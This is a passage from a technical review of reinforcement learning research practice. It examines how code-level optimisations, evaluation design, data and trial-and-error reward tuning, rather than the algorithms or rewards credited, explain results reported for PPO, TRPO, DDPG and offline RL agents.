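Tucker and colleagues could find these problems only because the researchers had published their code. Tucker and colleagues limit their conclusion to the tasks they tested. In a task where one wrong step sends the agent off a cliff, the choice of action matters much more, and an action-dependent baseline might help.

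### How TRPO and PPO limit each update

TRPO and PPO both collect a batch of experience with the current policy and use it to improve that policy. The batch gives reliable information only about similar policies, so a large update can make the agent much worse. Both therefore try to keep the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one.

They compare the two policies with the ratio ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s). If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the new one chooses it with probability 0.3, ρ is 1.5. TRPO solves this problem:

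maximise E[ρÂ], subject to D_KL(π_new ‖ π_old) ≤ δ.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. The equation limits the divergence to δ in every state, but in practice TRPO limits its average over the states in the batch. Even this takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to estimate the curvature of the divergence with respect to the parameters.

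PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead:

maximise E[min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)].

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2:

| Advantage | Ratio | ρÂ | Clipped version | Smaller of the two | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | becomes more likely |
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | no further change |
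| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | no further change |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | becomes less likely |

In the second and third rows, the objective is flat, so the agent gains nothing by moving the ratio further.

Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy's probability ratios beyond the limit, but the ratios can still exceed it. Every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so the first gradient step is the same as without clipping, and a large step can go well past the limit. When Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO on Humanoid, the largest ratios consistently exceeded 1 + ε.

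### Nine changes in the code

OpenAI's PPO code also contained changes that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, and that the TRPO code it was compared with did not have. Engstrom and colleagues call them code-level optimisations and list nine:

1. Value clipping limits how far each value estimate can move in one update.
2. Reward scaling divides rewards by a running measure of their spread.
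3. Orthogonal initialisation sets the network's starting weights in a particular way, with a different scale for each layer.
4. Learning-rate annealing reduces the step size as training goes on.
5. Reward clipping limits the scaled rewards, usually to between −5 and 5 or −10 and 10.
6. Observation normalisation gives the agent's measurements a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
7. Observation clipping then limits them, usually to between −10 and 10.
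8. The networks use tanh units.
9. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5.

Value clipping uses the loss max[(V − V_target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − V_target)²]. If the old estimate is 5, the target is 10 and ε is 0.2, then once the new estimate passes 5.2, the second term is larger and stays at 23.04, so the network stops learning from that example. A limit of 0.2 is tighter when the values are larger, so the effect of value clipping depends on how the rewards are scaled.

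Reward scaling works as follows:

1. The program keeps a running total R, which starts at 0.
2. After each reward r, it changes R to γR + r.
3. It adds the new R to a record of all earlier values and calculates their standard deviation.
4. It divides r by that standard deviation and gives the result to the agent.

With γ at 0.9 and three rewards of 1, R is 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. The standard deviation of these values is about 0.70, and dividing the third reward by it gives about 1.43. The program doesn't subtract the mean, so it avoids a constant shift like the one that led Kobayashi's agents to learn to let the pendulum fall.

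### Separating the code from the algorithm

Engstrom and colleagues began with the first four of the nine changes on the list, because they didn't have enough computing power to test every combination of all nine. They trained PPO with all 16 combinations of the four on Humanoid and Walker2d, using five seeds and a range of learning rates, and kept the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each made a large difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest returns. Value clipping didn't make a large difference.

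Next they compared the two algorithms with and without the optimisations. PPO-M is PPO without them, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. Each average return comes from at least 80 agents, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Version | Optimisations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] | 806 [785–827] |
| PPO-M | no | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 674 [656–695] |
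| TRPO+ | yes | 3,050 [2,976–3,126] | 2,466 [2,381–2,549] | 1,030 [979–1,083] |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 [2,709–2,873] | 2,043 [1,948–2,136] | 586 [576–596] |

The usual comparison is between PPO with code-level optimisations and TRPO without them, and PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d. Its lead falls to 242 points when both algorithms have the optimisations, and it trails by 56 when neither does. On Humanoid, TRPO with the optimisations (TRPO+) beats PPO by 224 points.

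These four numbers are enough to divide the gap between PPO and TRPO into two parts. On Walker2d, the optimisations add 557 points to PPO and 259 to TRPO, an average of 408. Switching from TRPO's update to PPO's adds 242 with the optimisations and −56 without them, an average of 93. The two averages add up to 501. The same calculation for all three tasks gives:

| Task | PPO's lead over TRPO | Average effect of the optimisations | Average effect of PPO's update |
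|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | 408 | 93 |
| Hopper | 470 | 397 | 73 |
| Humanoid | 220 | 288 | −68 |

The optimisations account for more than four fifths of PPO's lead on Walker2d and Hopper, and for all of it on Humanoid. They also have the bigger effect in Engstrom and colleagues' own summary, which reports what they call averages. Their formulas actually take the larger of the two differences, which on Walker2d gives 557 for the optimisations and 242 for the algorithm.

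They also say that the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to matter much once the optimisations are fixed. This is too strong, because the better algorithm depends on the task. PPO beats TRPO+ on Walker2d and loses to it on Humanoid, and the confidence intervals don't overlap in either case.

The Humanoid results also come from agents that could barely stay upright. With the standard survival bonus of 5 per step, an agent would need only about 200 of a possible 1,000 steps to reach even the best average score, 1,030. These agents were early in training, and the ranking might change if they trained longer.

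### PPO without clipping

Engstrom and colleagues also trained a version of PPO with the clipping of the ratio switched off. Because nobody knew which optimisations would suit it, they searched for the best combination:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without ratio clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| PPO-M (ratio clipping only) | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |

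The version with optimisations but no clipping scored higher than the version with clipping but no optimisations on all three tasks, although the difference on Walker2d was within the margin of error. It roughly matched full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid but scored 425 points lower on Walker2d. Clipping was therefore not needed for good results on Hopper and Humanoid, but it may have helped on Walker2d.

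A smaller learning rate may have taken the place of clipping. According to the paper's appendix, the search chose a policy learning rate for the version without clipping that was five to seven and a half times smaller than PPO's, and smaller steps also keep the new policy close to the old one. Perhaps clipping mainly lets PPO take larger steps safely, but testing this would require running both versions over the same range of learning rates. The search also changed other settings, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

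The optimisations also affected how far the policy moved. On Humanoid, the average KL divergence between successive policies kept rising in PPO-M, while in full PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell. Annealing is a likely reason, since it shrinks the steps over time, but Engstrom and colleagues didn't test it separately.

### How much the comparison proves

The experiment with four versions has three main weaknesses. It switched all the optimisations on or off together, so it can't show which ones produced the gain. It used only three tasks, all involving simulated walking robots. And the four versions didn't get the same amount of tuning.

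Engstrom and colleagues used the optimisations in OpenAI's code unchanged for PPO, but for TRPO+ they searched for the best combination and added a schedule that changed the KL limit during training, as a counterpart to annealing. On Humanoid, the search also lowered λ, a setting in the advantage estimate, from 0.95 to 0.85, while PPO and plain TRPO kept 0.95. TRPO+ may have won there partly because of these extra choices, and PPO might have done better against it with equal tuning.

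This doesn't affect the comparison between PPO-M and plain TRPO, which had similar searches and no optimisations. PPO-M was 56 points behind on Walker2d, 99 ahead on Hopper and 88 ahead on Humanoid, which are much smaller gaps than the usual comparison suggests. It is therefore well established that PPO's update alone doesn't explain its lead on these tasks, but it is less certain exactly how much of the lead comes from the update and how much from the optimisations. The paper's acknowledgements also thank Chloe Hsu for finding a bug in the first version of the PPO and TRPO code used for the study, which is another reason for caution.

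Engstrom and colleagues suggest that code-level optimisations might also explain the differences that Henderson and colleagues found between programs for the same algorithm.

### A test with 250,000 agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, studied individual choices on a much larger scale. They put more than 50 choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Changing one choice at a time can mislead because some choices depend on each other, as the best learning rate depends on the batch size, so they varied groups of related choices at random. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score someone could expect from trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

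The two studies partly agree about the four changes that Engstrom and colleagues tested in detail:

| Change | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | no clear benefit | harmful at every limit tried |
| Scaling | reward scaling needed for the best returns | normalising values crucial on two tasks, slightly helpful on two, harmful on Walker2d |
| Initialisation | needed for the best returns | general method mostly unimportant, scale of the policy's last layer very important |
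| Annealing | needed for the best returns | small gains on four of five tasks, 15% on Ant |

The two studies disagree most about Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues found that scaling helped. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the results may differ because they had switched off value clipping for this experiment. This is plausible because a fixed limit on changes to the value estimates is much tighter when the values are large, so scaling may have helped in the earlier study partly by making value clipping less harmful. Neither study tested this directly.

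The most surprising result was that making the initial weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, with no other change, improved performance on Humanoid by 66%. With these smaller weights, the robot's first actions are close to zero on average, whatever it observes. Few papers mention how they set these initial weights, so an algorithm could easily win a comparison because of them.

In this study, PPO's objective was the best of six on four tasks and among the best on HalfCheetah. When each objective had its best settings, PPO's still led on Humanoid and Ant, the two hardest tasks. The two objectives that did nothing to keep the new policy near the old one did worst on every task. TRPO wasn't one of the six, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that PPO's update is about as good as TRPO's.

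The results from Andrychowicz and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the success of PPO without clipping. Differences in how the studies scored agents may partly explain this. Engstrom and colleagues compared final rewards, while Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged returns over all of training, so an agent that needs small steps to stay stable would score lower for learning slowly.

Correct handling of time-outs, discussed in the previous section, made no difference here, probably because the limit was 1,000 steps and false endings were rare.

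### Thirty-seven details and three versions of PPO

By 2022, even "the PPO code" had become ambiguous. Huang, Dossa and colleagues (2022), in *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, went through the history of OpenAI's program and found that its revisions had changed the results. These are the Atari scores reported for three versions:

| OpenAI's PPO code | Breakout | Pong | BeamRider |
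|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, used for the PPO paper | 274.8 | 20.7 | 1,590 |
| October 2018 | 114.3 | 13.7 | 1,299 |
| January 2020 | 409.3 | 20.6 | 2,628 |

The scores come from separate reports, so differences in testing may explain some of the variation. Still, a new algorithm that scored 300 on Breakout would have beaten two of the three versions of PPO.

Huang and colleagues treated the 2020 version as the official one and listed everything a programmer must copy to reproduce it: 13 general details, 9 for Atari, 9 for robots, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for actions with several parts. One of the Atari details is to press the fire button at the start of games that don't begin without it. Huang and colleagues could find no paper that describes it, and apparently nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind knew where it came from.

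Huang and colleagues then wrote their own versions with these details and closely matched the original's scores. Other libraries that copied the same code also matched it, scoring about 400 points each on Breakout, while RLlib, which had its own design, reported 201. This shows that the details together are enough to reproduce PPO's results, but not which of them are necessary, because Huang and colleagues deliberately ran no ablations. They also copied the official code's mishandling of time-outs, although they thought it was wrong, to stay faithful to the original.

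Huang and colleagues argue that if PPO's objective performs about as well as TRPO's when the other details are the same, it is still the better choice because it needs much less computation. PPO was also originally promoted for its simplicity, and the ablations don't weaken that argument for it.

### PPO's poor reputation in multi-agent games

In games where several agents cooperate, researchers had the opposite prejudice and underrated PPO. PPO discards each batch of experience after a few updates, while algorithms such as QMIX reuse old experience from a replay buffer. Many researchers therefore concluded that PPO would need too much data, and preferred algorithms like QMIX.

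Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested that belief in four sets of tasks, including StarCraft battles, football drills and the card game Hanabi. They tuned QMIX with a search of the same size as PPO's. These are some of the success rates over six seeds:

| Task | PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3s5z vs. 3s6z | 84.4% | 82.8% |
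| StarCraft, corridor | 100.0% | 84.4% |
| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30 | 93.8% | 39.1% |
| StarCraft, 6h vs. 8z | 88.3% | 9.4% |
| Football, three against one | 88.0% | 8.1% |
| Football, corner kick | 65.5% | 16.1% |

PPO generally needed no more data than competing methods. With the same amount of data, it did at least as well as RODE, a newer StarCraft method, on 10 of 14 maps. In Hanabi, it matched or beat specialised methods in nearly every setting.

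Yu and colleagues attribute the results to five choices, several of which differ from normal practice with a single robot:

- They normalised the value targets, as Pop-Art does. This never hurt and was critical in a task where returns ranged from below −200 to 0.
- The value function received both the overall state of the game and each agent's own observations.
- They trained on each batch 5 or 10 times in hard tasks and usually without splitting it. People training robots often split a batch into 32 or 64 parts. In StarCraft, splitting it into only four made PPO fail on every map in that test, while leaving it whole worked best on 22 of 23 maps.
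- They kept ε below 0.2, the usual value for robots, to limit how much each agent changed at once.
- They used large batches.

Yu and colleagues suggest that repeated training on a batch is harmful because every agent's teammates are changing too. If all the agents change a lot in one update, each has adapted to behavior its teammates no longer show. The results for batch reuse and ε fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

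The experiments are good evidence that PPO can work well in these games and that the listed choices matter, since Yu and colleagues varied each in turn. They are weaker evidence about why PPO had a poor reputation. Some of the earlier poor results came from other policy-gradient algorithms, such as COMA, and Yu and colleagues didn't take a failed PPO experiment and fix it one setting at a time. The results also come only from games with discrete actions and shared rewards, nearly all of which had interchangeable agents.

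QMIX had been underrated in a similar way. It combines the agents' individual values into a team value under a monotonicity constraint, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Several later algorithms relaxed this constraint and were reported to score higher. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that these comparisons used inconsistent implementation tricks. With the same tricks for every algorithm, QMIX outperformed all its variants on the hardest StarCraft tasks. It won 100% of its games on the hard map 2c vs. 64zg, compared with 92.2% in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. The set-ups may have differed in other ways, but a search of equal size doesn't guarantee that each algorithm performs at its best.

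### Rankings that depend on the experiment

Besides code, the design of a comparison can affect which algorithm ranks higher. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that adds several improvements to it, using five seeds per game. Their ranking could change dramatically with the choice of Atari games.

Two researchers who use different libraries' default settings can train agents on different tasks without noticing. In Atari games with several lives, an episode can end when the player loses one life or when the game is over. Castro found that this choice has a large effect on DQN's scores in some cases. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end the episode at the first lost life by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium don't. A researcher who compares PPO from CleanRL with DQN from Dopamine, using the defaults,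 is therefore comparing agents trained with different episode endings.

The length of training matters as well. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, criticises the assumption that the best algorithm with a lot of data is also the best with little. Her argument builds on a known bound for a simplified setting, in which the total shortfall from the best possible return after K episodes grows roughly as d√K + √d × I × K. Here d is the number of features the model uses and I is the error that remains however long it trains. A small model has few features to learn but a larger permanent error:

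| Model | Shortfall after 10,000 episodes | Shortfall after 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Small (d = 10, I = 0.1) | about 4,200 | about 326,000 |
| Large (d = 100, I = 0.001) | about 10,100 | about 110,000 |

The small model starts ahead but later falls far behind. The theorem shows only that such reversals can happen, in a setting much simpler than a neural network playing Atari. Korkmaz also reports large experiments with Atari agents and concludes that a whole line of research on learning from little data drew incorrect conclusions from this assumption.

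The amount of tuning can also change how algorithms rank. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports up to 200 trials of different settings for each algorithm-dataset pair. In continuous-control tasks, 25 to 50 trials brought most of the improvement in the best score, but the ranking took longer to settle, so a researcher who stopped tuning when the scores levelled off could publish the wrong order. In discrete-control tasks, the ranking came close to its final order within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

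The same work finds that when researchers try only a few settings, the choice of settings can affect the result more than the choice of random seeds, a problem that extra seeds don't solve. Engstrom and colleagues averaged each result over at least 80 agents, which makes the averages precise but doesn't compensate for the wider search that TRPO+ received.

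## Results credited to the reward that came from the algorithm or data, 2019–2023

Experiments published between 2019 and 2023 showed that some results that might be attributed to the reward came from the learning algorithm, the training data, or a poor match between the reward and the algorithm. This mistake is easier to make with a single agent, whose failure can seem to come from a reward that is hard to find, or its success from a well-designed one. In the comparisons of PPO and TRPO, every agent trained on the same reward, so the reward couldn't explain the differences.

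### DDPG's failure after finding the reward

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere. Agents are usually thought to fail on such tasks because they hardly ever find the reward, as with the Lego-stacking arm that learned nothing when it was rewarded only for finished stacks. In *The problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) tested DDPG on a task where the reward is easy to find.

The agent starts at position 0 on a line and can move up to 0.1 to the left or right at each step. If it moves below 0, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends, so the smallest step to the left solves the task. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and episodes stop after 50 steps.

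With DDPG's usual exploration noise, only 94% of runs succeeded. That noise is weak at the start of each episode, so Matheron and colleagues replaced it with a rule that picks a random action 10% of the time. Every episode then had at least a 5% chance of success on its first step, whatever the agent had learned. About 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 steps. That is at least 2,000 episodes, so a failing agent would have received the reward roughly 100 times.

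In every failed run, the actor (the network that chooses actions) had learned to move 0.1 to the right from every position. It gets stuck there as follows:

1. Before the agent finds any reward, training still changes both networks. The actor quickly drifts to an extreme, either always 0.1 to the left or always 0.1 to the right.
2. Suppose it drifts to the right. The critic, which estimates the return of each action, learns that an action crossing 0 is worth 1. Every other action is worth 0, because the actor will keep moving right afterwards.
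3. The critic's training target for an action is r + γQ(s′, 0.1), where Q is the critic's own estimate and 0.1 is the actor's next move. That estimate is 0, so the target is 1 for a rewarded step and 0 for any other. The critic already predicts both correctly and stops changing.
4. The actor follows the slope of Q at its own action. Around 0.1 the critic's estimate is flat, so the slope is zero and the actor stops changing too.

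Stuck agents still collect rewarded steps, but these only match what the critic already predicts. To check this, Matheron and colleagues let some runs train for 20,000 steps and then collected all further data with the best possible policy. The stuck agents did not recover, which is strong evidence that a shortage of rewarded experience wasn't keeping them stuck.

The agent succeeded more often when it found the reward early. It always succeeded when it found the reward within the first 50 steps, as it did in 63% of runs, but only 87% of the time when it took more than 1,600 steps. An early reward can correct the actor before it has drifted far. This partly supports the usual explanation of how the failure starts, but that explanation is wrong about why the failure continues.

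The actor drifted to the right in about half of the runs, yet only 1% failed. A neural network can't reproduce the sudden jump from 0 to 1 exactly, and it usually produces a slope that leads the actor back to the reward. In a failed run that Matheron and colleagues examined, the network's output instead had a dip between the actor's action and the rewarded ones. Their proof of the deadlock assumes a perfect critic, so it shows that the deadlock can occur but not how often it occurs with real networks.

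They also changed the actor's update without changing the reward. Their variant, DDPG-argmax, samples 100 actions, picks the one with the highest estimated value and trains the actor towards it. At position 0, about half of the sampled actions cross into the rewarded region, so a flat slope no longer matters. The success rate quickly reached 100%. SAC, which chooses its actions partly at random, also solved the task.

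The evidence is weaker for larger tasks. Matheron and colleagues gave HalfCheetah a reward of 2 whenever it ran faster than a set speed and 0 otherwise. Over six seeds, DDPG found rewards but did worse than DDPG-argmax. When a good pre-trained policy took over for one episode in 20, DDPG did much better but still didn't solve the task, while DDPG-argmax did about as well as before. They conclude that the actor's update is DDPG's main weakness, but the improvement from better data suggests that exploration was also part of the problem here. They acknowledge that other known faults of such algorithms may have contributed.

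*ETGL-DDPG* (2024) still gives three mostly familiar reasons for DDPG's trouble with sparse rewards: it explores poorly by adding noise, it rarely replays rewarded steps, and information about rewards spreads slowly. All three can matter in a large maze. In the deadlock, though, the information doesn't spread at all, and replaying rewarded steps more often wouldn't help.

TD3 uses the same kind of updates, so it can get stuck in the same way. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes part of its TD3 results to this deadlock, after a reward designed to reduce the number of steps failed to do so. That reward wasn't sparse, but its value function would also be flat in places. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on an analogy, which is much weaker evidence than swapping the update. In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy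 Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) describe a broader version of the problem, in which the critic's estimate has several peaks and the actor settles on one that isn't the highest. Their remedy also changes the actor, by training several and using the action with the highest estimate.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't try actions for itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested whether such an agent's success comes from the recorded rewards by replacing them with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1.

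They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. The table shows average scores over ten seeds for one of them, ATAC, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. "Medium" data comes from a moderately good policy, "medium-replay" from many policies of varying quality, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of medium and expert policies:

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
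|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the first dataset, an agent rewarded for the opposite of the task scored about twice as high as the behaviour it learned from. Copying can't explain this, because behavioural cloning, which only copies, scored 53.3.

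Li and colleagues attribute the result to two things working together, the first of which is pessimism. An offline agent can't test an action that is missing from its data, and many offline algorithms therefore assume the worst about it. This gives the agent an incentive to stay in situations the data covers for as long as it can, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct.

Suppose an algorithm values anything outside its data at −200 and uses a discount factor of 0.99. If every recorded step has the same reward, the returns are:

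| Reward per step | Leaves the data after 50 steps | After 500 steps | Never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −121 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (the average random reward) | −101 | 48 | 50 |
| −1 | −161 | −101 | −100 |

Staying is best in every row, even when the reward is −1 per step. If the ending were worth 0, as it ordinarily is, an agent with that reward would try to finish at once, as Kobayashi's pendulum agents did.

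The result also depends on the data. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings come from robots that hop well. In the medium dataset, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. An agent trained to stay within this data has to keep hopping, because the recordings show few other ways to stay upright for long.

Li and colleagues state the argument formally. A pessimistic enough algorithm approximately solves this problem:

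maximise the return under the recorded reward, subject to never leaving the data.

The paper says the data has a positive bias if, for each wrong reward under consideration, every solution to this problem is also good under the true reward. It proves that the algorithm then learns a nearly optimal policy from any of those rewards. The proof also requires that the data cover the states and actions of the best policy, and it ignores the practical difficulty of finding a policy that never leaves the data.

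### When wrong rewards fail

The reward matters again when the data contains many ways to survive. Hopper's medium-replay data includes both good and bad ways to stay upright, and ATAC's score dropped from 101.5 with the true reward to 48.1 with the negated one. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't separate good behaviour from bad. On its medium-expert data, the wrong rewards produced scores far below those from simply copying the data. The expert data is an exception because it contains little except good behaviour.

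More varied data, which researchers usually want, can therefore make an offline agent depend more on a correct reward. If the data is biased towards unwanted behaviour, even the right reward may not correct it.

The algorithm also has to be pessimistic enough. Removing the transitions in which the robot falls was enough to make CQL, a popular offline algorithm, fail on Walker2d's medium data, even with the true reward. CQL scored 81.4 with the original data and the true reward. It scored 2.0 when Li and colleagues set the rewards to zero and also removed those transitions, so that falling would count as leaving the data. When they removed the transitions but kept the true reward, CQL scored 2.1. ATAC barely changed in the same test, from 86.8 to 86.4.

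The way the data was prepared also gave the agents information about the task, even when the rewards were wrong. Removing falls from the data, for example, teaches an agent to avoid them. In 15 robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues marked success as a real ending and failure as a time-out, and they note that the original data, without these markers, would generally have no positive bias. With the markers, ATAC inserted a peg in 82% of trials with the true reward and 92% with the negated one, compared with 58% for behavioural cloning. On opening a drawer, however, the success rate was 35% with zero rewards, 72% with the true reward and 88% for cloning.

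Li and colleagues also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, from up to four settings, by measuring true scores in test runs, then used new seeds for the final results. A designer without the true reward couldn't choose settings this way, so the experiments show what pessimism and data can achieve together, but not that a designer can do without a reward.

They recommend training with wrong rewards as a control, and they turn the result into a measure of the data's bias:

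bias = J* / (J* − J_worst),

where J* is the best achievable score and J_worst is the lowest score from the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100, ATAC's results give 11.8 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. A high number means that a good score says little about the reward.

This control is especially useful for methods that learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of recordings. If zeros work as well as the learned reward, a high score doesn't show that the method learned what people wanted. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same three wrong-reward tests for each of its datasets, and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses datasets on which random and constant rewards fail. Random rewards later worked surprisingly well in language-model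 training too, though for different reasons.

### Rewards tuned to one learner

Researchers often adjust a reward until their agent learns well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox and colleagues, reports that all eight publications whose authors described how they designed the reward had used this kind of trial and error. Of the ten papers it examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, so readers usually couldn't tell what had been adjusted.

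Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked whether a reward tuned by trial and error suits only the algorithm used to test it. They call a reward overfitted if it beats an alternative with the original algorithm and settings but does worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

The test task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Each reward function is written as four numbers, which are the rewards for being, in order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. The true score corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1].

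Booth and colleagues first trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, the older method on which DQN is based. They ranked the functions by the true score that agents accumulated during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They repeated this with different deep learning algorithms for 107 reward functions that experts had written. The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other:

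| Comparison | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Double DQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Double DQN | 107 | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings put only about 53.5% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

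These figures probably overstate the problem. Each average comes from ten training runs, and random variation between runs lowers a correlation even when the underlying rankings agree. Repeating the experiment with identical settings would show how much it lowers it. Changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour earns the most return, so those rows reflect a change of task as well as a change of learner. The learning-rate row avoids this problem because a learning rate doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

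Individual cases are more convincing. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], Double DQN accumulated a true score of 232,055 over training, while A2C accumulated 107. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward because the gap was so large, so they ran it another 30 times. Double DQN then averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000.

A2C could learn the task from the plain true score, which was the best of the 107 rewards for both A2C and PPO, but anyone who saw only this comparison would think A2C was a poor algorithm for it. A new algorithm is at the same disadvantage whenever it is trained with a reward tuned for an older one. Ablations can mislead in the same way. If researchers tuned the reward with a component switched on, removing that component may lower performance only because the reward no longer fits.

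### How experts chose their rewards

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could on the same task. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 rewards on average, and 97% added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

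Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but not when they were in opposite ones. One participant chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], reasoning that it was better to be free of thirst than of hunger. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there, and if it takes the nine-step walk to the food, it has only about a 40% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty again.

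Participants tended to rate how good each situation was and forget that the agent would add the ratings up. Of the 30 participants, 83% reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The return comparison would have revealed this mistake before training.

Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier arrangements. They classed 15 of them (68%) as having overfitted their rewards, meaning that an earlier, rejected reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 points with Double DQN, PPO or A2C at standard settings. One participant had rejected [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with Double DQN, and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

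This test is fairly lenient, because 20,000 points is only 2% of the highest conceivable total of a million, and falling short with one of three algorithms was enough to count. Booth and colleagues also didn't test the rewards with the participants' own algorithms and settings, so the result doesn't show that the submitted rewards worked better with those. The participant's final reward was far larger than the rejected one, so its scale may have caused the failure. The 68% mainly suggests that people often discard rewards that would have worked better with another learner.

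Booth and colleagues suggest specifying the reward twice, once to define the task and once as a training setting that may differ between algorithms. Researchers would compare algorithms using only the first reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes measuring how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, without running a learning algorithm. This could expose an invalid reward, but it could not show that only a particular algorithm can learn from a valid one.

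Language models now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that write several rewards, train a policy on each and revise the most successful one. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to 89% success with PPO and the worst to 0%. Booth and colleagues warned against choosing rewards by how well PPO learns from them, and these systems do so much faster.

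Higher scores in these systems didn't reliably mean better behaviour either. On simulated humanoid tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was responsible, the researchers wrote simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place. These scripts earned comparable rewards, so the benchmark's reward was at fault.

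### What a developer would have changed in vain

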